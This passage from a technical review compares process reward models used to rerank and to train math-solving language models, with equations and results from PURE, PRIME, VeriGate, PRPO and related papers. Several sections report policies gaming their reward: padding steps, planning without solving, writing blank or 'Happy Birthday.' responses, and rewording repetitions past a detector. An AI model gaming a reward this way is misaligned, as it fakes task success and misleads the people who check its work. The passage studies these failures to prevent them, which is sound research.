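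A PRM's blind spots are less of a problem for reranking. The candidates come from a frozen generator, and developers often train the PRM on solutions from that same generator, as Lightman and colleagues did. A blind spot does no harm if the generator never writes the kind of solution that the PRM misjudges. Tiwari and colleagues found a blind spot in Qwen's PRM, which mostly kept its scores high when they paired solutions with unrelated questions. Skywork's PRM typically lowered its scores by about 0.8. This flaw barely affects reranking, since a generator nearly always answers the question it was asked, but a policy in training could learn to answer an easier question instead.

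*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the argument more exactly. A reward model that can't represent human judgement perfectly has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's. Training on a fixed reward model may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. The argument doesn't apply to a reward model that can represent human judgement exactly and has learned it, because its scores would stay correct as the policy changed.

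Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on the dataset's responses and another on the policy's own responses. The first was right on 76.2% of pairs from the dataset but on only 58.7% of pairs from the policy, while the second was right on 63.0% of the dataset pairs and 66.0% of the policy pairs. On a benchmark built from the dataset, the first model would have scored well above the second. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but much less accurate on the policy's responses were poor rewards and tended to cause reward hacking.

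PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels have a further problem, because their scores depend on the completer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error of such a PRM into two parts:

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

Here r is the PRM's score for a step, π₁ is the completer behind the labels, π₂ is the policy that now writes the solutions, and q is the chance that each would succeed from that step. Suppose the completer succeeds from a step 30% of the time, and training raises the policy's chance to 80%. A score of 0.3 is then accurate for the completer but 0.5 too low for the policy. An equal error on every step would cancel when training subtracts the baseline. But if the policy has become much better at algebra and no better at geometry, the PRM will underrate its algebraic steps. A PRM for correctness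 avoids this second part of the error, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

### Telling the explanations apart

If a reward model's scores are too close together, both the score and the accuracy should stay nearly flat during training, since the slow-training bound applies to both. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained on PRM scores alone, the score rose steeply while accuracy stayed low, so spacing can't explain those runs. It also can't explain why accuracy fell in the padding experiment, because a flat objective makes a policy slow to get worse as well as slow to improve. To test for a spacing problem, researchers could train twice from the same policy, once on the PRM's scores and once on evenly spaced scores in the same order. If the policy learned faster in the second run, spacing was at least part of the problem. With GRPO, multiplying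 the scores by a constant wouldn't test this, because the division removes the constant.

Optimization pressure and distribution shift are harder to separate, because training harder on the score also moves the policy further from the original generator. One approach is to compare the accuracy of best-of-N selections and the trained policy's solutions at equal PRM scores. If accuracy is the same, optimization pressure is enough to explain the result. If the trained policy is less accurate, it has probably found solutions that the original generator would hardly ever write. This comparison only covers scores that best-of-N can reach.

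Another approach is to score the trained policy's solutions with a second PRM, trained on the same data from a different random start. If the policy has exploited chance errors in the first PRM, the second should score those solutions lower. If both PRMs overrate them, the cause is something they share, such as a gap in their training data. The Math-Shepherd experiment came close to this test, because PPO with the PRM also eliminated the ORM's lead over majority voting on MATH.

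New labels would provide stronger evidence. If people labeled the steps in random samples from several stages of training, researchers could see when the PRM's error rate began to rise and on what kinds of steps. For a Monte Carlo PRM, they could also have both the original completer and the current policy finish the same partial solutions. If the PRM's scores still matched the completer's success rate but not the policy's, the PRM would still be accurate for the completer, and the mismatch would be due to changes in the policy.

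## How should step scores be turned into a training reward?

Clip and Delta stopped the padding, but the PRM still added less than a point to greedy accuracy on MATH. Some later designs change what a step's score measures or how much the steps that follow count towards it. Others update the PRM during training, or use it mainly where checked answers give the policy no training signal.

### Crediting a step with the progress it makes

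Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.3 before a step that restates the question, and still 0.3 afterwards. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores the step 0.3, although it achieved nothing. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change in the chance of success instead:

$$A^{\mu}_h = Q^{\mu}_h - Q^{\mu}_{h-1}$$

Here Q is the chance that a language model μ, called the prover, reaches the right answer from the end of step h. The restatement now earns 0. A step that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 earns +0.3, and a mistake that then lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.5. The researchers train a model to predict this progress and add it, with a weight α, to the policy's own chance of success:

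$$Q^{\pi}_h + \alpha A^{\mu}_h$$

In the policy gradient, the checked answer of the finished solution serves as an estimate of the first term.

Each step gets credit only for its own progress. An ordinary return would also add the progress of all later steps. The prover's intermediate chances of success would then cancel, leaving the final outcome minus its chance before step h. That chance doesn't depend on what the policy writes at step h, so it acts as a baseline, and the update would be the same on average as if only the final answer were checked and rewarded.

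The prover must differ from the policy for the same reason. If they are the same model, the progress term equals the policy's chance of success after the step minus its chance before the step. The chance before the step is again only a baseline, so the extra reward makes the average update larger without changing its direction.

The prover should also be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so either way the progress is close to zero. One way to vary a prover's strength is to let it make K attempts with the policy and keep a correct one if there is any. Its chance of success is then

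$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K$$

Suppose the policy can take step A, after which it succeeds 10% of the time, or step B, after which it succeeds 30% of the time.

| Prover | Chance after A | Chance after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts double the difference between the steps, and 32 attempts nearly erase it. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves a simplified policy, assuming exact values. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good. The bound does not require the prover to be better than the policy.

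When policies were rewarded for a strong prover's raw chance of success, they learned to rephrase the question without solving it, because a strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question as well as from the original.

### Search and training gains from progress rewards

*Rewarding Progress* measures gains both at test time and in training. The policies were Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. At test time, the researchers mainly used beam search, which extends only the most promising partial solutions after each step. They also tried using the same combined score to rerank finished solutions.

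| Use | Alternative | Models | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking, 128 samples | reranking with an ORM | 9B | about 4% |
| Beam search | reranking with an ORM | 2B, 9B, 27B | 8–10% |
| Training | reinforcement learning on outcomes only | 2B, 9B | over 7% |

The paper calls its training baseline "ORM-RL", but the baseline's formula gives a verifiable reward for matching the known answer. The gain is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found over the same kind of baseline. The policy also reached the baseline's accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples.

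However, the table doesn't show one PRM's gain carrying over from reranking to training. For the main search results, the prover was the best of four attempts by the policy. For training, the researchers tried the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models as provers, and the 2B model worked better for both policies. The beam search figure also includes the benefit of searching step by step, which reranking lacks. The results do support the idea that the same principle, rewarding progress under a different model, can help in both uses.

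Progress rewards also seem to have widened the range of problems the policy could solve. For the 2B model, pass@N was over 7% higher than after outcome-only training for every N up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from, probably because its solutions had become too similar. A progress reward can still encourage a useful step in a failed solution, whereas an outcome reward discourages every step in it. The pass@N gain contrasts with *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning left pass@K unchanged.

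The policies overtook their provers within a few updates, yet a fixed progress model kept helping. This is encouraging because a Monte Carlo PRM's scores can go out of date. Setlur and colleagues expect updating the prover to help further, but they did not test this. They also leave open how to automatically choose a good prover for a policy that keeps changing.

### Crediting a solution with its worst step

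The minimum rule that Cheng and colleagues used in place of the sum belongs to a method called PURE. If a solution is as good as its worst step w, they argue, training should maximize the lowest score:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and every step before it get the lowest score as their return, because the earlier steps led to the bad one. Later steps get nothing, since they can't change the minimum. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

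$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

PURE uses a small temperature, T = 0.1, so nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Its PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, as in this five-step example. The first two steps plan the solution, and the third contains the main mistake.

| Step | PRM score | Return, sum | Return, exact minimum | Return, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
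| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.01 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the sum strongly encourages the two planning steps and discourages the mistake. Over many updates, this teaches the policy to plan without solving anything. In one of the paper's examples, the policy answered a trigonometry problem with seven headed steps describing which identities to use, and never calculated a value. Under the minimum, the planning steps lose as much credit as the mistake they led to. This removes the incentive to stop at planning, but it also penalizes two sound steps and gives step 4 no credit for being correct.

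#### PURE's three training runs

Cheng and colleagues first tested their PRM as a reranker. Choosing among 1,024 solutions from a DeepSeek 7B model, it got 62.6% right on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K the figures were 91.6% and 89.7%.

The training runs used about 8,000 MATH problems and three kinds of reward. One run used only the PRM, another used only answer checks, and the third used the PRM on every problem plus answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table gives average greedy accuracy on five math benchmarks.

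| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Checked answers only | PRM, plus answers to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on the PRM alone did about as well as training on checked answers. The runs with the PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. However, the PRM's human labels gave it information that the answer-only run lacked.

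The best-known result, 53.3% against 48.3%, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the combined run scored 82.5% and the answer-only run 60.0%. That nine-problem difference accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points, and the average gain on the other four benchmarks is only 0.6 points. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is smaller, at 3.8 points, but more convincing, because four of the five benchmarks improved by 4 to 5 points each. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates the scores of unstable runs most.

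#### The hacking that remained

Every PRM-only run eventually failed. In the run shown in the paper, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the PRM reward rose. The policy had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores a step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that no solution follows. Tiwari and colleagues saw the same weakness in the minimum rule. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main runs.

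A poor choice of baseline caused a different failure. The researchers subtracted an average step reward at every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, and the PRM then scored the whole solution as a single step. Subtracting the baseline at every token, averaged over the maximum response length, removed this bias.

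Checking answers wasn't a complete safeguard either. In a run with doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. The policy had produced long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check. Treating such solutions as wrong didn't solve the problem, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words that the repetition detector missed.

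### Keeping the PRM up to date with outcome labels

PURE's PRM stays fixed while the policy changes. Updating it would normally require new step labels throughout training, but human labeling is slow and producing labels by sampling takes a lot of compute. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for step labels with a method called PRIME. It uses a type of reward model from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that learns from outcomes but scores every token, the small unit of text a language model writes at a time.

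The PRM in PRIME is itself a language model, φ. Its score for a solution y measures how much more likely φ is to write that solution than a reference model is:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To train it, the researchers convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ and compare that with the checked outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is

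$$-\,o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

This is ordinary ORM training. The step-level information comes from the form of the score. A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum:

$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

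Each term is the reward for one token. PRIME uses a β of 0.05, so if φ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If φ gives it 0.15 instead, the reward is about −0.035.

A sum can be split in many ways, so it isn't obvious that these terms say anything about individual tokens. To see why they do, consider all the ways in which the reference model could continue a partial solution. Averaged over those continuations, the probability ratio for the remaining text is exactly 1, because the probabilities that φ assigns to all possible continuations add up to 1. Only the ratios for the text so far are left:

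$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right] = \sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

The left side is a forecast of the final score from the partial solution, with extra weight on high-scoring continuations. The running total of token rewards therefore equals this forecast, so each token's reward is the change it makes to the forecast. This is a form of progress reward, with the reference model as the prover.

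#### The training loop

The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so at first every token reward is zero. In each round, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. It scores the remaining solutions with the PRM, updates the PRM on their outcomes, and then updates the policy using both the token rewards and the answer checks. The PRM thus keeps learning from the latest solutions, using the same answer checks that the policy update already requires.

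Cui and colleagues tested whether these updates matter by training another PRM in advance on 500,000 extra responses. At first it told right solutions from wrong ones well, but when they froze it, its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose and the policy did better. The best policy came from the PRM that had no advance training. This is direct evidence that a fixed PRM goes out of date, and that data from other models doesn't make up for it.

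They then added PRIME to four training algorithms and compared each with the same algorithm using only checked answers. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 28.8% on five math and two programming benchmarks before reinforcement learning. The table shows the averages after 240 training steps. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, with no baseline.

| Algorithm | Checked answers only | With PRIME | Gain |
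|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% | +4.1 |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | +3.6 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | +1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% | +1.7 |

With RLOO, PRIME matched or beat the baseline on all seven benchmarks, and it was still 3.7% ahead in a longer run of 800 steps. PRIME took 28% longer per training step but needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training accuracy.

#### Is the gain from step-level credit?

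For each token, the return in PRIME is the sum of the token rewards from that point onward. Leaving the baseline aside, most of the sum cancels, leaving the PRM's score for the complete solution minus its forecast before the token. The forecast again acts as a baseline. If the PRM predicted outcomes perfectly, the process reward would just count the outcome a second time. Cui and colleagues therefore describe PRIME as reward shaping, which in theory speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

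One of their tests helps show where the gain comes from. When they used the PRM's forecasts only as a baseline for the checked answer, average accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for REINFORCE without the PRM. Using the PRM's token rewards in the return gave 37.8%. The formulas for these two uses of the PRM differ only by its score for the complete solution. The extra 1.2 points are therefore evidence for adding an up-to-date outcome score, but little evidence about the value of judging individual steps. Gao and colleagues had found no benefit from adding an ORM to checked answers, but their ORM was fixed.

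Explicit step labels may not add much to this kind of PRM. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement over training on outcomes alone. PRIME still needs the outcomes, because its PRM learns only from them.

### Using step scores where checked answers give no signal

PRIME uses token rewards on every problem it keeps. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal and colleagues instead use a PRM only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. In such a group every GRPO advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing about how to solve the problem. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G samples fail with probability

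$$(1-p)^G$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, all G = 8 attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, or 66%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all its attempts on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training and on 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO.

VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged if at least one solution in the group is right. If all are wrong, it adds up the PRM scores from each step onward and normalizes the sums across the group:

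$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k} \qquad\qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

Here r is the score of step k in solution i. Steps in a wrong solution can now get positive updates if they led to better reasoning than the group's average.

The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if every sum in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor, and concludes that this rules out one common kind of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps. Suppose two wrong solutions have two and four steps, all scored 0.9. Their first steps have sums of 1.8 and 3.6, and the mean across all six steps is 1.95, so the longer solution's first step gets a positive advantage and the shorter one's gets a negative advantage. The gate limits the damage, since padding is rewarded only on problems where every sample fails.

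The experiments suggest that the gate matters more than the formula behind it. The table shows averages over six math benchmarks for a Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct policy trained on MATH.

| Reward | When the PRM applies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, GRPO | never | 24.8% |
| Checked answers, Dr. GRPO | never | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores | always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores | only if all samples are wrong | 26.7% |
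| VeriGate's sums | always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's sums | only if all samples are wrong | 27.8% |

Adding the gate raised accuracy by 16.7 points with the product and by 6.1 points with VeriGate's own reward. With the gate, the two formulas differed by only 1.1 points.

The paper reports that VeriGate improved accuracy by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on AMC counts as 84%. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO were 3.0 and 1.6. The gain over Dr. GRPO, tested only on the smaller model, was 1.2 points.

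A second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, also scored the trained policies' solutions. The policy trained on the product of Qwen's step scores averaged 0.51 under Qwen's PRM but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 under Qwen's and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd's. The two policies had about the same accuracy, under 2%. The first policy had evidently learned to exploit weaknesses specific to Qwen's PRM.

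### Shifting step scores by the outcome

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM on every problem but shifts all of a solution's step scores up or down according to its outcome. The method is meant to prevent a collapse that the researchers saw when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on process rewards alone, where responses got shorter until they were meaningless fragments. The researchers hypothesize that a few low-scoring early steps make the policy less likely to reach the good steps that follow, but they describe their mathematical argument for this as incomplete.

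In PRPO, each token's advantage is its standardized step score plus the outcome advantage of the whole solution:

$$A_t = \frac{r_t - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \operatorname{mean}(R)\big)$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. R is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for excess length. If half the solutions in a group are right, the mean R is 0, ignoring the penalty.

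| Step score | In a right solution | In a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.38 | +0.38 |
| 0.3 | +0.31 | −1.69 |

A weak step in a right solution and a strong step in a wrong one both still get a small positive update. If all the solutions are wrong, the outcome term is zero and the PRM alone determines the update, as in VeriGate. The same happens if all the solutions are right, whereas VeriGate doesn't use the PRM in that case.

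The fixed constants help keep training stable. When Ding and colleagues instead standardized the step scores within each group, the best accuracy was almost the same (64.0%, against 64.4% with fixed constants), but accuracy fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. As the policy improves, the spread of the scores shrinks, so standardizing can give a good step a large negative advantage even if it scores only slightly below the others.

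PRPO's accuracy also depends heavily on how it divides a solution into steps. It places the boundaries at five tokens where the policy was least certain about what to write next, which often fall at words such as "however". Cutting solutions into equal parts instead reduced accuracy on MATH from 64.4% to 29.8%, and cutting at random points reduced it to 2.4%. A segment that mixes good and bad reasoning gets a single score, so training rewards or penalizes both together.

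### Which designs have been compared with one another?

Most of these papers compare their own method with checked answers, and their starting models, training problems and benchmarks all differ, so their gains can't be ranked. Only Ding and colleagues trained two of the five designs, PRPO and PURE, from the same models on the same data. They also tested a simpler reward that adds the average step score to the outcome. The table gives greedy accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

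| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, GRPO | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Average step score added | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| PRPO with the average step score added | 66.0% | 70.6% |

PRPO beat PURE by one problem on the smaller model and three on the larger, differences well within chance. On the 7B model, PURE had the higher average pass@K on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, while PRPO had the higher average on AIME 2025. The conditions also weren't quite equal, because PURE's outcome reward was 0 or 1 with no length penalty, and the researchers stopped each run at a different epoch. For the smaller model, GRPO's result comes from epoch 2 and the other methods' results come from epochs 7 to 10.

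Cheng and colleagues compared PURE with PRIME only by testing PRIME's released model, which averaged 48.9%. PURE averaged 49.3% with the PRM alone and 53.3% in the combined run. The two projects used different training problems, and PRIME's model was first trained on 230,000 worked solutions, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward.

Two comparisons with related methods used the same setup for both methods. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates each step's progress by sampling continuations from the policy. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model and the same number of training steps, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours. VeriGate averaged 39.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for TreeRPO, which gets its step rewards by branching each solution into a tree of continuations. Neither *Rewarding Progress*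 nor *VeriGate* tests its reward against any of the other four designs.

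## Does a better reranker make a better training reward?

Testing a PRM as a reranker takes little compute, because every PRM can score the same stored solutions. Testing it as a reward takes a full training run. If reranking results predicted training results, developers could compare many PRMs by reranking and train a policy only on the winner. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, report a case where this method would have failed. They trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with human step labels (sPRM) and one without labels (uPRM). As rerankers, they scored 60.0% and 60.1%. But all three policies collapsed when trained with sPRM as the reward, while only one did with uPRM.

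Four other studies report both reranking and training results for several reward models. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares its conditional reward model (CRM) with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its prefix-value model (IPVRM) with an implicit PRM, the kind PRIME uses, and with DPO-RM, which learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its ER-PRM with PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares ORMs of two sizes.

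| Reward model | Selection | Training | Policy | Runs per reward | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPRM | 60.1% | 47.3% | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3 | 43.2%, checked answers |
| sPRM | 60.0% | 45.8% | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3 | 43.2%, checked answers |
| CRM | 55.7% | 52.4% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | single figures | 50.9%, checked answers |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.7% | 46.8% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | single figures | 50.9%, checked answers |
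| PQM | 54.6% | 46.8% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | single figures | 50.9%, checked answers |
| IPVRM | 28.1% | 16.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | single figures | 14.5%, checked answers |
| DPO-RM | 26.3% | 14.0% | Qwen3-0.6B | single figures | 14.5%, checked answers |
| Implicit PRM | 25.1% | 13.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | single figures | 14.5%, checked answers |
| ER-PRM | 39.1% | 32.5% | Mistral-7B | 5 | 28.6%, before training |
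| Soft-label PRM | 38.6% | 30.4% | Mistral-7B | 5 | 28.6%, before training |
| Hard-label PRM | 38.5% | 31.5% | Mistral-7B | 5 | 28.6%, before training |
| 32B ORM | higher | 53.5% | GLM4-9B | single figures | 50.7%, before training |
| 9B ORM | lower | 52.3% | GLM4-9B | single figures | 50.7%, before training |

The percentages are comparable only within a study, because the problems, generators and numbers of samples differ between studies. The training figures for CRM and competing methods are averages over MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. They exclude three contests with 30 or 40 problems each, where a few lucky answers can change the result by ten points.

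In every study the best reranker was also the best reward. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in four of the five studies the winner is the researchers' own method, and winning only one of the two tests would have made a weaker paper. The comparison reward models are less open to this bias, but their order is less clear. The ordinary PRM and PQM tied on both tests. The soft-label PRM scored 0.1 points higher than the hard-label PRM in selection but 1.1 points lower in training. Only DPO-RM and the implicit PRM were clearly ranked in the same order on both tests.

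### A tie in reranking and a collapse in training

uPRM gets its training signal from a language model's own probabilities. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a solution with a plus sign after each step marked as correct and a minus sign after the first step marked as wrong. The score for the claim that step j is the first mistake is

$$S(j) = \log p^-_j + \sum_{t<j} \log p^+_t$$

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the model gives to a plus and a minus after a step. Suppose p⁺ is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three steps. The probability that the first mistake is at step three is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The probability is 0.10 for a first mistake at step one, 0.18 for step two and 0.22 for no mistake.

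Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions in one long text, so the marks proposed for earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. They use reinforcement learning to train the PRM to propose marks with a high joint score. In early experiments, this score rewarded giving every solution the same mark, so they added a penalty for batches in which nearly all solutions got "first step wrong" or "no mistake". They took the solutions from PRM800K without the labels. They trained sPRM from the same base model on the same solutions, but used the human labels and ordinary supervised training.

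The reranking test distinguished PRMs poorly. Choosing among eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model, ten PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% over three benchmarks, while a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. The researchers also ranked solutions by the last step's score, which may have understated sPRM's performance because that method tends to work poorly for PRMs trained on human labels.

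For training, the team used PURE's code, which rewards a solution with roughly its lowest step score. The two tests therefore combined step scores differently. The team ran each combination of policy and reward with three random seeds, and a full run lasted 532 updates. "Some answers" in the table means that a program also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench | Average | Weights tested |
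|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Checked answers | 74.1% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 47.7% | final |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sPRM | – | – | – | – | none usable |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sPRM + some answers | 75.4% | 29.4% | 36.9% | 47.2% | before collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uPRM | 73.2% | 35.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% | before collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uPRM + some answers | 73.2% | 35.8% | 35.7% | 48.2% | before collapse |
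| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checked answers | 80.1% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 52.6% | final |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | sPRM, with or without answers | – | – | – | – | none usable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | uPRM | 82.9% | 37.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% | final |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | uPRM + some answers | 82.1% | 36.3% | 43.8% | 54.1% | final |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Checked answers | 70.0% | 26.0% | 33.5% | 43.2% | final |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | sPRM | 74.7% | 27.8% | 35.0% | 45.8% | before collapse |
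| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | sPRM + some answers | 74.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% | 46.5% | before collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | uPRM | 73.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% | 47.3% | final |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | uPRM + some answers | 74.3% | 31.5% | 35.8% | 47.2% | final |

#### Reporting the last checkpoint before the collapse

The researchers saved each policy every 50 updates. When a run collapsed, they reported the last save before the collapse, or nothing if it collapsed before the first save. This makes sPRM look better than it was. A policy that writes blank answers gets nothing right, so testing the final weights would have put sPRM near zero for all three policies and uPRM near zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The three settings where sPRM failed fastest, out of six, have no results at all. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B with sPRM and some answers come from two runs, because the third failed before its first save.

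In another respect, the rule works against sPRM. On the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, sPRM's runs stopped early while uPRM's ran to completion, so some of uPRM's lead may come from extra training.

This kind of collapse is easy to notice without an answer key because the responses suddenly shrink to almost nothing. A developer who watches for it can return to an earlier checkpoint, so the table's figures are the relevant ones in that case. They show only a modest difference between the two PRMs. On the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, uPRM leads by 1.5 points on average, although sPRM is ahead on MATH-500. With some answers added, uPRM leads by 0.7 points on that policy and 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B. The lead on Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from MinervaMath, where the two remaining sPRM runs differed widely.

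The evidence for uPRM's robustness is that its runs collapsed later than sPRM's or not at all. With sPRM alone, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at about update 30 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B before update 50, while the smallest policy lasted several hundred updates. With uPRM alone, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at about update 100 and the two math policies never collapsed. Checking a tenth of the answers had prevented collapse in PURE's main runs, but it didn't prevent it for any policy trained with sPRM. The smallest policy collapsed earlier with the checks than without them.

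#### Two ways of hacking the reward

Policies trained on sPRM learned to output nothing or only a pair of line breaks, which sPRM scored at about 0.65. The policy that collapsed under uPRM wrote one correct opening step and stopped. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote the equations for the two cases but didn't solve them, and uPRM scored that response 0.99.

A fully trained math model almost never writes a blank solution or stops after one step, so best-of-8 can't reveal either weakness and therefore can't distinguish between the two PRMs.

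uPRM and sPRM differ both in their labels and in how the researchers trained them. To find out which mattered, Gadetsky and colleagues had uPRM label the PRM800K solutions and trained a third PRM on those labels with sPRM's supervised method. The blank answers disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited the reward, but by putting its entire solution into one long step, which at least leaves room for a right answer. The pattern of the labels thus seems to decide which kind of hacking appears. The team hasn't worked out what it is about the human labels that makes a blank response look good.

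### Where the order carried over

Selection predicts training best when the training is itself a form of selection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each training question, kept the ones their PRM scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy to imitate them. They tested three kinds of label, all based on sampling 16 completions from each step. If a share p of the completions reach the right answer, ER-PRM's label is

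$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

This is close to the soft label p when η is near zero, and it approaches the hard label as η grows. For example, if 4 of the 16 completions succeed, the soft label is 0.25, the hard label is 1, and the ER-PRM label with η = 2 is 0.48. The formula comes from the theory of training with a KL penalty, in which a step's value depends more on its best continuations than on the average one.

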